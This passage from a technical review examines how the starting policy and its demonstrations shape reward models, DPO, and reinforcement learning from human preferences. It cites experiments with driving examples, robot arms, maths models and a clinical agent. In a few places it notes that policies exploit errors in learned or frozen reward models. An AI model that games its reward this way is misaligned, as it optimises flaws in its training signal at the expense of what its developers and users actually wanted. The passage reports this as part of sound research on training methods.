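Later experiments found larger effects. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues, 2025) trained reward models on the same comparisons from different starting points. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) did the same with another set of comparisons and a harder test. Both used Tulu 3, an open model whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. The scores are mostly averages of how often the reward model identified the better answer.

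| Starting weights | Ahrabian and colleagues | Malik and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before any fine-tuning | 72.9 | 64.9 |
| Tulu 3 after supervised fine-tuning | 84.2 | 68.2 |
| Tulu 3 after preference training | 81.6 | 68.7 |
| Tulu 3 after reinforcement learning | 80.2 | 68.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct (Meta's own fine-tuned version) | 83.2 | 72.8 |

Starting from a model that had learned from demonstrations improved the score by 11 points in one study and 3 in the other. The studies had conflicting results on whether the later stages help. Ahrabian and colleagues' comparison dataset was small, so their results depended more on the starting weights. Their biggest gain was on safety questions, where the score rose from 64.7 to 84.9. They suggest this happened because fine-tuning had exposed the model to many relevant examples. If so, the reward model learned something about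 safety from the demonstrations that it hadn't learned from the comparisons.

That influence helped because the demonstrations matched the test's standard for a safe answer. Neither study used demonstrations that contained a bad habit, so the studies don't show whether a reward model would learn to reward one.

There is some evidence that reward models inherit preferences as well as skill from their base models. Malik and colleagues had reward models score answers from eight language models to 977 prompts. Reward models built on the same base model ranked answers from that model, or from its close relatives, slightly higher than other reward models did. The pattern held when they separately analysed reward models trained on different comparisons. A reward model that starts from the clone may therefore slightly favour the clone's style, even if nobody judged that style better.

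Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, found a similar effect in reward models' values. They used reward models to score hundreds of single words as answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Models built on Google's Gemma tended to rank words about relationships, such as "love", relatively higher, while those built on Meta's Llama tended to do so for words about individual achievement and freedom. When the researchers trained their own reward models on both bases with identical comparisons and settings, the difference reappeared and was "surprisingly durable".

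They traced this difference back to the models before fine-tuning, so it didn't come from demonstrations. The effect was medium-sized, and few people ask a chatbot for one-word answers about the greatest thing ever, but that rarity may be why the difference lasted. If the comparisons rarely covered such answers, they left the scores nearly as undetermined as the bus's, and the starting weights determined them instead.

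Engineers also have a practical reason to keep the reward model related to the policy. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train Tulu 3 with reinforcement learning, starting from the version fine-tuned on demonstrations. That version averaged 54.1 on a set of standard tests. Reward models built on Tulu 3 and trained on matching prompts raised the average to about 60, apart from a few that the researchers had deliberately made bad. Reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored higher on the reward benchmark, but the policies trained with them reached only 54.5 to 56.4.

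Tulu 3 and Llama Instruct come from the same pretrained model, so the difference must come from the later training, which included demonstrations. The Llama-based reward models were better than the Tulu-based ones at picking the best of 16 answers from Tulu, so poor ranking of Tulu's answers doesn't explain why they worked badly for training a policy.

### When an accurate reward barely changes the policy

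A possible explanation from Razin and colleagues is that a reward model has to separate the answers the starting policy gives. They define reward variance as the variance of the scores across a policy's answers to a prompt, which equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two random answers.

In the driver example, the reward is 1.39 higher for careful driving than for fast driving. The variance of the reward is 0.48 if the clone drives each way half the time, 0.17 if it is careful on one trip in ten, and 0.02 if it is careful on one trip in a hundred. The comparisons and the reward are the same in all three cases.

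Their main theorem gives a minimum time for policy gradient methods, the family of reinforcement learning algorithms that includes PPO, to raise the average reward by a fixed amount. This minimum grows as the inverse cube root of the variance, so it is ten times longer when the variance is a thousand times smaller. The bound applies to both the true reward and the learned one, however accurate the reward model is. Low variance makes the gradient small, so each training step changes the policy very little. Razin and colleagues prove that the higher derivatives are small too, so the gradient can't grow quickly.

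They also prove two consequences for a simplified policy that has a separate parameter for every answer. A perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower at improving the policy than one that ranks almost every pair wrongly. The best reward model for one starting policy can also be arbitrarily slow for another. For example, a reward model that gives a high score to just one excellent answer improves the policy quickly if the policy sometimes gives that answer, but very slowly if it almost never does. The proofs assume exact gradients, whereas real training estimates them from samples.

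Razin and colleagues tested this in experiments with Pythia-2.8B. They put all the reward models on the same scale and added a version of ArmoRM with the same rankings but smaller differences between scores.

| Source of the reward | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% |
| Trained on an even mixture | 0.555 | 64.0% |
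| Trained only on UltraFeedback answers | 0.314 | 58.7% |
| ArmoRM, the stand-in for the human judge | 0.256 | 100% |
| ArmoRM with smaller differences | 0.111 | 100% |

After one pass through the prompts, the variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the improvement in the true reward (ArmoRM's score), compared with −0.28 for accuracy on the policy's answers. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. Early in training, training on one of the learned reward models raised ArmoRM's score faster than training on ArmoRM directly. That advantage didn't last, because policies trained on learned rewards stopped improving sooner and sometimes got worse as they exploited errors in those rewards.

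These correlations come from a handful of reward models, one of which the researchers built to be accurate and slow, so the negative correlation for accuracy shouldn't be taken as a general rule. In a second experiment with public reward models, the one with the highest variance was inaccurate, and it produced the largest gain in its own score but not in the true reward. Multiplying every score by a constant also raises the variance, but in preliminary tests it didn't change the pattern, probably because it amplifies the noise too.

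Low variance could explain why Llama-based reward models chose well among Tulu's answers but trained Tulu badly. Picking the best of 16 requires only a correct ranking, while policy gradient training also needs differences in score. Malik and colleagues didn't measure the variance, so this is a guess.

The results also show a benefit to selecting the clone's own answers for comparison. Training the reward on them doubled the reward variance compared with training on UltraFeedback. The reward is still unreliable on answers unlike the clone's, but it is more useful early in training.

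### The implicit reward in direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) still involves a reward, even without a separate reward model, and the reference policy is part of that reward's definition. Solving the formula for the best policy under the KL penalty for the reward gives

$$r(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}+\beta\log Z$$

The last term cancels when the Bradley–Terry model subtracts one reward from another. DPO puts the policy it is training, π, in place of π\*, and adjusts it until

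$$P(A\succ B)=\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(B)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B)}\right)$$

fits people's choices. The implicit reward of a behaviour is β times the logarithm of how much likelier the new policy makes it than the reference policy does.

With β at 1 and the driver's clone as the reference, DPO raises careful driving from 10 to 31 percent of trips, which gives it an implicit reward of 1.12. Fast driving falls from 90 to 69 percent and gets −0.26. The gap is 1.39, as the comparisons require. A reference that drives each way half the time would give the same gap, but the trained car would drive carefully far more often. The comparisons determine the difference in reward, but how often the car must drive carefully to produce it depends on the reference policy.

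The ratio is unreliable for rare behaviour. Raheja and Pochhi point out that the implicit reward is undefined where the reference probability is zero and poorly calibrated where it is small. Suppose the clone gives one behaviour a probability of one in a million and another one in a billion, and the new policy gives both one in a million. With β at 1, the second behaviour's implicit reward is 6.9 higher, which implies that people would prefer it to the first by a thousand to one. Yet both behaviours are unlikely, and the clone's tiny probabilities may be mostly noise.

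Christian and colleagues ran into this problem when they used the same kind of ratio to compare Gemma with Llama. Junk words that neither model would produce could get extreme scores. They fixed this by multiplying each log-ratio by the average of the two models' probabilities, so that a word could get an extreme score only if at least one model might produce it. After this correction, "Freedom" had the highest score for Llama relative to Gemma, and "Love" had the lowest apart from a formatting symbol.

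DPO also constrains behaviour that nobody compared less than a learned reward with an explicit KL penalty does. The driver's comparisons fix only the ratio of careful to fast trips. A policy could cut both by nine tenths, spend the remaining 90 percent of trips behind a bus, and have the same DPO loss. Following the bus would then have a very large implicit reward, though the driver had never judged it. Training starts from the clone and changes it gradually, so the policy is unlikely to go this far, but the loss doesn't rule it out. Raheja and Pochhi explain that DPO enforces the KL constraint only at the optimum, not during training. They describe a hybrid method that adds a KL penalty measured on the policy's own new answers, which would penalize the bus trips.

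### Do fresh comparisons solve the problem?

An engineer could reply that people can keep comparing the policy's behaviour as it changes, so the reward model will learn about states that the cloned policy never reached. The Atari study supports this, since the policy persistently exploited the reward model only when that model was frozen and received no new comparisons.

The reply works well for behaviour that the reward model scores too highly. Suppose the clone follows a bus on one trip in a thousand, β is 0.5, and the reward model has learned that slower is better. The best policy under the penalty would follow a bus on 9 percent of trips, and about 18 percent of new comparison pairs would include such a trip. If the driver hates following buses, these comparisons will soon provide the data to correct the reward model.

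Fresh comparisons are poor at correcting the reward model when it scores a behaviour too low. If the network relies on the gap to the vehicle in front, the share of trips spent behind a bus drops from 0.1 to 0.04 percent, and fewer than one fresh pair in a thousand includes such a trip. If the driver would have loved a slow ride behind a bus, the comparisons would rarely reveal it. The fresh pairs come from the current policy, which was initialized from demonstrations and then trained on the existing reward. This is less dangerous than exploitation because the car only misses an improvement, but it means that the starting policy may still matter after more rounds of comparison.

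New comparisons also don't remove the influence of copied weights. Malik and colleagues note that when developers retrain a reward model, they can start with the weights of the improved policy, which was itself trained starting from the clone.

Developers vary in how much they use fresh comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues write that they could repeat the cycle of comparison and training indefinitely, but only some of InstructGPT's comparisons involved policies already trained with reinforcement learning. Basic DPO uses a fixed set of comparisons, though Raheja and Pochhi describe an iterative version that collects new ones from the current policy.

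A more direct remedy is to compare behaviour from other sources. The comparisons released with Tulu 3 include about 270,000 pairs, with answers from a wide range of models as well as from Tulu itself. An engineer with the driver's car could record or simulate a trip behind a bus and include it in the comparisons. The engineer could do this even if the clone had never followed a bus, but somebody would have to think of that situation first.

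## Without a penalty, does the starting policy still decide what is learned?

Suppose the engineer did think of the bus. Someone recorded a few trips behind one, and the driver compared them with other trips and liked them best. Suppose also that the reward model is now right about every style, and that the engineer sets β to zero. The objective then no longer depends on the demonstrations, and the best possible policy follows a bus on every trip. But reinforcement learning still has to find that policy, and it learns only from the trips the car takes, which the clone determines at first.

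### What a rare behaviour costs

A policy that produces a behaviour with probability p needs 1/p tries on average to produce it once. If the clone follows a bus on 1 percent of trips, the first such trip comes after about 100 trips on average, and there is a 95 percent chance of at least one in 299 trips. If it follows a bus on one trip in a million, the average wait is a million trips. A simulator that runs 1,000 trips an hour takes six minutes to run 100 trips and about six weeks to run a million.

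One bus trip isn't enough, either. Take the simplest policy gradient method and a policy with a separate adjustable score θ for each style, which a softmax turns into probabilities. Each training step changes a style's score in proportion to

$$\frac{\partial \bar r}{\partial \theta_y}=\pi(y)\,\big(r(y)-\bar r\big)$$

where r̄ is the policy's current average reward. This is the exact gradient, with no sampling noise, and the style's probability still multiplies everything. With two styles, the number of steps needed to bring the better one up to half of all trips is roughly proportional to 1/p when p is small. A one-in-a-million start therefore takes about 10,000 times as long as a 1 percent start. The theorem on reward variance by Razin and colleagues, which covers learned rewards, points the same way, since a style that almost never appears adds almost nothing to the variance.

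Without a penalty, exact training reaches the better style in the limit from any starting probability above zero, whether the clone began at 1 percent or one in a million. But every real run stops at some point, and the policy it has produced by then depends on the clone.

The same formula can make a good style rarer during training. Suppose the rewards are 0 for fast driving, 0.9 for careful driving and 1 for following a bus. Partway through training, the car drives carefully on 80 percent of trips and uses the other two styles on 10 percent each, so its average reward is 0.82. The gradient is 0.8 × 0.08, or 0.064, for careful driving and 0.1 × 0.18, or 0.018, for following a bus. The gradient for careful driving is more than three times as large, although careful driving earns the lower reward. As a result, the share of bus trips falls even while the average reward rises. That share recovers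 only after fast trips have mostly disappeared, and by then it may be very small.

Huang and colleagues' theorem about such a collapse under a weak KL penalty also covers training with no penalty (β = 0). In their example, drawing a handful of answers from the starting policy and keeping the one with the highest reward would work well, while training loses an answer that the starting policy gave quite often.

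Real networks share parameters between styles. If the reward for careful trips teaches the network to slow down in general, bus-following may become more likely before the car has ever done it. Sharing can also make a rare behaviour less likely if it looks like a bad one. So 1/p is a good estimate of how long a behaviour takes to turn up if nothing else changes, and a rougher guide to how long training takes.

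### Can a better algorithm avoid the cost?

Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, studied how far any algorithm can make up for a poor starting policy. They assume that the learner is given the set of possible answers, but not the answers' probabilities under the starting policy or their features (the measurements that describe an answer). It can get this information only through a sampling oracle, which takes a prompt and returns an answer drawn from a policy, along with that answer's features. The weak version of the oracle always samples from the starting policy, while the strong version can sample from any policy in the class the learner is searching. The learner can also query the reward of an answer, which might come from a verifier or a human labeler. Foster and colleagues count samples and reward queries separately,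 because samples take computing time and rewards may take a person's attention.

They measure the quality of the start by its coverage coefficient:

$$C_{\mathrm{cov}}=\max_{x,y}\;\frac{\pi^*_\beta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

This coefficient is the largest factor by which the best policy under the penalty raises the probability of any answer. In the driver's original case, with β at 1, the best policy drives carefully on 31 percent of trips and the clone on 10 percent, so the coefficient is 3.1. As β falls towards zero, the coefficient approaches 10. If the clone uses the driver's favourite style on one trip in a million, it approaches a million instead.

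Foster and colleagues prove that on some problems, any algorithm must draw at least about as many samples as the coverage coefficient, up to a cap that grows exponentially with 1/β, unless it queries rewards for a number of answers comparable to the total number of possible answers. The proof assumes that answers have enough features. In the hard case, one hidden answer has a high reward, and the starting policy rarely gives it. The learner can keep sampling from the starting policy until the answer appears, or try other policies until one gives it often. The number of policies to try grows exponentially with the number of features, so the strong oracle doesn't help much.

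The cap connects this result to the penalty. With a large β, the best policy can't be far from the clone, so the search takes little computation. An engineer who lowers β to escape the demonstrator's habits wants a policy further from the clone, which may take more computation to find. The demonstrations then have less influence on the objective, but they still affect how long the search takes. The theorem requires a positive β, so it doesn't strictly cover removing the penalty altogether, but the cap rises without limit as β approaches zero.

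However, poor coverage needn't increase the number of rewards the learner needs. Foster and colleagues' algorithm, SpannerSampling, draws many answers from the starting policy and collects rewards only for pairs of answers that differ in ways the already scored pairs don't cover. It then fits a reward to these scores and uses further samples from the starting policy to imitate a better policy. The number of samples grows with the coverage coefficient, but the number of rewards doesn't. This suits learning from people, since a computer can simulate a million trips, far more than people will watch. Foster and colleagues note that the algorithm extends readily to comparisons, so this result bears on learned rewards more directly than most work on exploration does.

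This depends on how the policy explores. Foster and colleagues show that even when coverage is good, changing only the training objective, such as by adding a novelty bonus, can't in general give both low data needs and a reasonable running time. SpannerSampling avoids this by using extra computation each time it produces an answer. All the proofs concern simple policies that are linear in fixed features. They also don't cover adding a demonstration of the missing behaviour, which is the engineer's easiest option.

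For language models, the probabilities can get extremely small because an answer consists of many steps. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) analyses simplified language models in which each prompt has one right answer and a rule checks the model's answer. If the starting model gives the right answer with probability α, the number of checks needed grows in proportion to 1/α. If the model does little better than guessing, that number can grow exponentially with the length of the answer. With 20 steps and 10 options at each, a guess has a 1 in 10<sup>20</sup> chance of being right.

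With a reward after every step, the learner can get the first step right, then the second, so in the worst case the number of attempts it needs grows with 20 times 10 instead of 10 to the power of 20. In Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu's simulation, rewards for whole answers left the average success rate at zero on prompts where the model had almost no chance at the start, while step-by-step rewards raised it. Their rewards are verifiable, so this result applies to learned rewards only by analogy. The analogy seems reasonable where people judge partial progress, as the raters did when they marked moments within an episode in the Playhouse.

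### What a clone can leave out

The clone can also miss things that the demonstrator does only occasionally. If the invented driver is careful on one trip in ten on average, there is a 35 percent chance that ten recorded trips will include no careful driving. A clone that copies the recorded frequencies will then give careful driving a probability of zero, and a program that learns only from the clone's trips will never find it.

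Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior Behavioral Cloning*, analyse this problem and propose a remedy. They say that a policy achieves demonstrator action coverage with parameter γ if, in every situation and for every action,

$$\pi(a\mid s)\;\ge\;\gamma\,\pi_{\mathrm{dem}}(a\mid s)$$

where π<sub>dem</sub> is the demonstrator's true policy, which the recordings only sample. If γ is 0.1, the policy takes each of the demonstrator's actions at least a tenth as often as the demonstrator does. Finding an action may therefore take up to ten times as many tries as it would with the demonstrator at the wheel. If γ is zero, some of the demonstrator's actions may never appear.

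Behavioural cloning gives no useful guarantee of this kind. Wagenmaker and colleagues construct a case in which, with fewer than 1/(20ε) demonstrations, at least half of all possible recordings produce a clone so limited that no policy restricted to its actions comes within ε of the demonstrator's reward. With ε at 0.001, that means fewer than 50 demonstrations. More practice with the clone doesn't help, because its trips contain no information about the missing action. Yet judged by the usual standard, how well the clone itself performs, no other way of learning from the same recordings is much better in the worst case.

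Adding random actions gives every action some chance of being tried, but it also makes the policy act at random in situations where the demonstrations clearly show what to do. To keep the policy about as good as the clone, the engineer can add only a little randomness, and less of it as the number of demonstrations grows. With so little randomness, the policy takes a very long time to try actions the clone leaves out.

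Wagenmaker and colleagues' method, posterior behavioural cloning, adds randomness where the recordings leave the demonstrator's behaviour uncertain. In the simple case, they start by treating all possible demonstrators as equally likely, update on the recordings by Bayes' rule, and average over the demonstrators that remain plausible. This amounts to adding one imaginary observation of every action. They then mix the result with the ordinary clone. For the driver, with three possible styles and each trip counted as one choice, their formula gives the average a weight of one third:

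| Style | Recorded trips | Ordinary clone | Average over plausible drivers | Final mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 9 | 90% | 77% | 86% |
| Careful | 1 | 10% | 15% | 12% |
| Behind a bus | 0 | 0% | 8% | 2.6% |

The mixture's worst-case performance guarantee matches the clone's up to a constant factor. For the demonstrator's rarer actions, γ is roughly 1/(A + H), ignoring logarithmic factors, where A is the number of actions and H is the number of steps in an episode. A proof shows that no method with the clone's guarantee can do much better when H is small compared with A.

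A robot arm can't count actions this way because it never makes exactly the same movement twice, so Wagenmaker and colleagues use an approximation:

1. They make many versions of the demonstration data, each by drawing examples at random from the original set, with repeats allowed.
2. They train a network on each version to predict the demonstrator's movement.
3. For each recorded situation, they measure how much the networks disagree.
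4. They train one policy on the original demonstrations, adding random noise to each recorded movement in proportion to that disagreement.
5. They improve the policy with reinforcement learning as usual.

The noise is small where the demonstrations agree, and the policy acts much like one trained by ordinary behavior cloning, but it produces a wider range of movements where the demonstrations are sparse.

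On 16 simulated kitchen tasks, the ordinary clone succeeded 22 percent of the time and the posterior clone 24 percent. To improve them, the researchers ran each policy, recorded which attempts succeeded, and trained a network to estimate how good each movement was. At every step, the robot sampled several movements from its policy and made the movement with the highest estimate. After 2,000 attempts, success was 36 percent with the ordinary clone, 48 percent with a clone trained on uniformly noisy movements, and 63 percent with the posterior clone. On three single-task tests, the posterior clone's lead over the ordinary clone was smaller, at about 13, 8 and 2 percentage points.

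They also tried a real robot arm, with 10 demonstrations of putting a toy corn cob in a pot and 100 practice attempts per task. With practice, successes at that task rose from 3 to 5 out of 20 for the ordinary clone and from 7 to 13 for the posterior clone. At picking up a banana, which the demonstrations didn't show, successes rose from 2 to 10 for the ordinary clone and from 4 to 16 for the posterior clone. Twenty trials per figure is not many, but the posterior clone did better on both tasks.

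Better exploration may not be the reason for these gains. On a simulated lifting task, the researchers used one clone to collect the practice attempts and another to supply the movements that the robot chose from afterwards:

| Practice attempts from | Final movements from | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary clone | Ordinary clone | 68% |
| Ordinary clone | Posterior clone | 83% |
| Posterior clone | Ordinary clone | 29% |
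| Posterior clone | Posterior clone | 81% |

The posterior clone helped by offering a wider choice of movements at the end. Its practice data were no better than the ordinary clone's. The test covers one task and one way of improving a policy. The two effects can't be separated this way in methods that keep adjusting the policy as it practises.

All the robot experiments used a verifiable reward, success or failure at the task. The more serious limitation when demonstrations and comparisons conflict is that the method covers only what the demonstrator might do, and the judge may prefer something else. In the driver's case, the bus gets a probability of 2.6 percent only because ten trips are too few to rule it out. After a thousand trips without a bus, the average over plausible drivers would give it a probability of about one in a thousand. The better the recordings establish the driver's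 habits, the less probability the method gives to a style that the driver would enjoy but never uses.

### Keeping a language model varied

Enough supervised fine-tuning can make a language model answer a question in much the same way nearly every time. Several recent methods change the fine-tuning to prevent this. Their main experiments use mathematics problems with checkable answers, so they show how varied answers help when the reward is verifiable.

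In *Learning While Staying Curious* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026), rewarding entropy directly during fine-tuning made the model more varied but slightly less accurate, because it raised the probability of wrong names and numbers as well as different lines of reasoning. The paper's alternative, CurioSFT, trains the model partly on the demonstrations and partly to match a slower-moving copy of itself with slightly flattened probabilities. The flattening keeps the options in the same order, so it mostly spreads probability over words that were already plausible. It is stronger where the copy is uncertain, such as at "wait" or "alternatively", and weak where the copy is nearly certain of a fact.

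*Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) borrows a technique from PPO. When a word's probability has risen more than 28 percent above its value in a recent copy of the model, the loss stops pushing it up. The copy is updated regularly, so the model can still learn the demonstrations, but in small steps.

*PriFT* (Wang, Salzmann and colleagues, 2026) weights each word in a demonstration based on how plausible it was under the model before fine-tuning. One version uses the word's original probability as the weight. Another, PriFT-mass, keeps a word only if it and all equally or less likely words had a combined original probability of at least one half.

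The table gives average accuracy on mathematics tests. The models, data and tests differ between rows, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

| Method and model | Before RL: ordinary fine-tuning | Before RL: new method | After RL: ordinary fine-tuning | After RL: new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CurioSFT, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 48.5% | 51.0% | 53.7% | 58.7% |
| Proximal fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 48.0% | 47.0% | 52.4% | 53.3% |
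| PriFT-mass, Qwen3-8B-Base | 23.2% | 39.2% | 42.7% | 47.7% |

All three led after reinforcement learning (RL), but the reasons seem to differ. CurioSFT's lead doubled during RL, from 2.5 points to 5, as one would expect if the model had kept more options to explore. Its final lead was smaller on two other models, at 2.3 and 2.0 points. Proximal fine-tuning started a point behind and finished a point ahead. This modest gain also appeared on a Llama model.

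PriFT's lead shrank from 16 points to 5, so most of its advantage was already there before RL. The share of problems that a model solves at least once in 16 tries is a closer measure of coverage. After RL on Qwen3-8B-Base, that share was lower for PriFT-mass (67.6 percent) than for ordinary fine-tuning (70.2 percent), but on a smaller model it was higher (67.2 percent against 61.6). These results suggest that PriFT is a better way of fine-tuning, but they are weaker evidence that it leaves more for RL to find.

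PriFT also gives less weight to the parts of a demonstration that the pretrained model assigned low probability, so the policy starts out behaving more like that model and less like the demonstrator. A low-probability word may be a mistake, or it may reflect expert knowledge that the model lacked.

Variety alone doesn't explain the results. In the CurioSFT experiments, a rival method called GEM had the highest entropy after fine-tuning, 0.66 against CurioSFT's 0.43, but reached only 56.2 percent after RL. Even ordinary fine-tuning raised the model's entropy, from 0.15 to 0.31. Options help when they have a fair chance of being right, and average entropy doesn't separate these from noise.

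A starting policy's score before RL does not reliably predict how well it will do afterwards. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) found that fine-tuning on more diverse mathematics data, rather than repeated data, gave results about 5 percent worse before RL but nearly 6 percent better after it. *GUI Exploration Lab* (2025) trained agents to navigate screens, using starting policies that had made one to five passes through the demonstrations. The policy with a single pass began RL with a lower reward, learned faster and finished highest. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) reports no significant correlation between accuracy before and after RL, though every kind of fine-tuning it tried, even on faulty demonstrations, gave better results than no fine-tuning. Engineers therefore have reason to test a few less-trained candidates all the way through RL.

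Zhu and colleagues also ran a test with comparisons in place of verifiable rewards. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base on the preferred answers from UltraFeedback, then trained it on the comparisons with DPO. On Arena-Hard, a test of open-ended answers, DPO raised the model's win rate from 17.9 to 26.5 percent after ordinary fine-tuning and from 11.4 to 36.4 percent after proximal fine-tuning. Doubling the proximal fine-tuning raised the win rate before DPO to 17.4 percent but lowered the win rate after DPO to 30.2 percent.

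This is the closest of these experiments to learning from human preferences, but DPO trained on a fixed set of answers here, so the model didn't have to find good ones by sampling. Zhu and colleagues instead point to preference collapse, in which an overconfident reference policy outweighs the comparisons. The demonstrations were also the winning answers from the comparisons, so the two sources agreed.

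With a learned reward, a more varied start has a drawback that doesn't show up with a verifiable reward, because the policy will try more behaviour that nobody has compared. But if people compare the policy's own clips, this variety also gives them more to judge. About 5 in 100 random pairs from the driver's posterior clone would include a trip behind a bus, while a clone that copied the recorded frequencies would supply none. None of these experiments collected new comparisons from a more varied policy, so they don't show whether the better clips would make up for the extra errors.

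## Can later reward training undo faulty demonstrations?

Demonstrations can be wrong as well as incomplete. If the hypothetical driver tailgates, the clone will tailgate too, and the engineer has to hope that reward training removes the habit. Two papers tested whether it can by spoiling demonstrations on purpose. In one, reinforcement learning made up for almost any amount of wrong arithmetic in the demonstrations, but in the other, it failed to restore reliable handling of emergencies after the researchers had removed most of the examples.

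### Wrong arithmetic

In *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, Misra, Vinod and Dai used a small language model, OLMo-2-1B, and GSM8K, a set of school word problems with worked solutions. They sorted 601 of the model's wrong solutions by kind of mistake and found that six kinds covered about 94 percent of them. A program then inserted one of these mistakes into a correct solution and recalculated everything after it. In one example, the solution multiplies by 2 instead of dividing, so a class of 18 students becomes a class of 72.

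They varied the kind of mistake, its position, the share of faulty demonstrations, and whether the reasoning, the final answer or both were wrong. This gave 361 sets of demonstrations, including one clean set for comparison. After fine-tuning on each set, they applied group relative policy optimization (GRPO). In GRPO, the model answers each problem several times, here eight, and training reinforces the answers that score above the group's average. At this stage they used unaltered problems and checked the answers with a rule.

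The table counts a problem as solved if at least one of two attempts is right.

| Demonstrations | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 35.00% |
| Correct full solutions | 43.61% | 60.71% |
| Full solutions, all spoiled (average) | 13.80% | about 60% |
| Eight wrong three-line examples | – | 69.30% |

At every level of corruption, the average result after reinforcement learning was within half a point of the result from clean demonstrations. After training on the worst single set of demonstrations, the model solved only about 0.04 percent of problems, but after reinforcement learning it was less than two points behind the clean-demonstration result.

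In one of the three-line examples, the question is 655 + 115, the reasoning is a single equation that gives 26, and the final answer is 26. Misra and colleagues explain why these examples work by separating form from function. Fine-tuning teaches form, which is the layout of a solution, with the reasoning between one pair of markers and the answer after another. Reinforcement learning then finds function, which is the reasoning that makes the answer right. On this account, wrong demonstrations do little lasting harm if they are laid out correctly.

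This account fits the results, but "form" may be largely a matter of answer formatting. The checker accepts an answer only if it follows the right marker, so a model with no demonstrations could work out the right number and still receive no reward. Part of the rise from 35 to 69 percent may come from learning to put the answer after that marker. The original model could also do some of the arithmetic before reinforcement learning, since it solved 22 percent of the problems on a single try. Given 32 tries per problem, the model trained without demonstrations solved 80 percent after reinforcement learning, and models trained from the other starting points beat that by less than 10 percentage points.

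Wrong sums worked, but they aren't necessarily better than right ones. Eight correct three-line examples led to only 60.93 percent, but larger sets of correct ones reached nearly 70. Correct and incorrect examples both usually led to better results than the full solutions. Misra and colleagues suspect that training on thousands of detailed solutions narrows what the model later tries. They tested one small model on one dataset, so the result may not hold for harder problems or larger models.

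### Missing emergencies

*Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (Murphy and Saenz, 2026) studied a gap in the demonstrations. Its agent, built on the medical language model MedGemma-4B, meets a simulated patient with chest or abdominal pain. The agent can ask about 18 findings, one at a time, before choosing one of five actions. Its score is the value of that action for the patient's hidden condition, minus 0.03 for each question.

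Because Murphy and Saenz wrote the simulator, they could calculate the best sequence of questions and decisions for any patient. They used these sequences as the expert demonstrations and as the standard for the tests. For one emergency patient, the best sequence is to ask four questions and order emergency treatment, which scores 0.83. Asking one question and admitting the patient scores 0.17.

They fine-tuned one version of the agent on demonstrations with no high-risk patients, and it never ordered emergency treatment. They fine-tuned another with 30 percent of the high-risk demonstrations left in. That version ordered emergency treatment in 21 percent of its attempts, so they tried to repair it with two forms of GRPO. The first adds a bonus for informative questions during training:

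$$R_{\text{train}} = U(\mu,a)-0.03\,n+\lambda\sum_t \Phi_t$$

Here U is the value of action a for condition μ, n is the number of questions, and Φ<sub>t</sub> is how much the answer to question t reduces uncertainty about the condition. The weight λ sets the size of the bonus. The second method trains asking and deciding with separate rewards. For testing, Murphy and Saenz used the score without the bonus.

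| | Before reinforcement learning | Bonus for informative questions | Separate rewards for asking and deciding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score, high-risk patients | −0.285 | +0.092 | +0.040 |
| High-risk patients with at least one expert-grade attempt in 12 | 100% | 14% | 36% |
| Average score, all patients | +0.337 | +0.236 | +0.292 |
| Questions per patient | 3.0 | 2.2 | 4.3 |

Before reinforcement learning, the agent usually handled emergencies badly but occasionally made an expert-grade attempt, meaning one that scored within 0.03 of the expert. Afterwards, its typical attempt was less bad, but its expert-grade attempts had mostly disappeared. The agent asked high-risk patients only 1.4 questions on average with the bonus, while with separate rewards it asked too many questions of patients who had nothing serious wrong.

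Whether this counts as partial repair depends on how people would use the agent. Someone who runs it once per patient should care about the average, which improved for high-risk patients. But most of the good behaviour was lost, which matters to anyone who planned to train the agent further or pick the best of several attempts.

This evidence is much more limited than the arithmetic study's. It comes from one training seed and 14 high-risk patients, so the last two percentages in the second row represent two and five patients. The patients are synthetic, and the researchers themselves chose the values of the actions. They didn't try ordinary GRPO, the method that repaired the arithmetic, on this faulty agent. They trained for only 60 steps, while Misra and colleagues trained for 40,000 and continued until accuracy stopped rising, so a longer run might have repaired the agent more or damaged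 it more.

### Why repair might work in one case and fail in the other

The theory of coverage suggests first checking whether the policy still produces the right behaviour. GRPO learns from differences in reward within a group of attempts, so if none of the eight attempts in a group contains emergency treatment, training can't reinforce it.

Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues tested this directly in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026). They fine-tuned some models to produce one film quotation about a box of chocolates and others to avoid it, then rewarded the models for producing it.

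| Model | Fine-tuning | Produces the quotation before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | None added | 3.52% | 99.9% |
| Qwen2-7B | To avoid it | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | None added | 0.48% | 10.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | To produce it | 14.04% | 98.7% |

Fine-tuning a model to avoid a sentence is a stronger intervention than leaving the sentence out of its demonstrations, so the zeros come from an extreme case. Still, they support Murphy and Saenz's decision not to try to repair the agent that never ordered emergency treatment.

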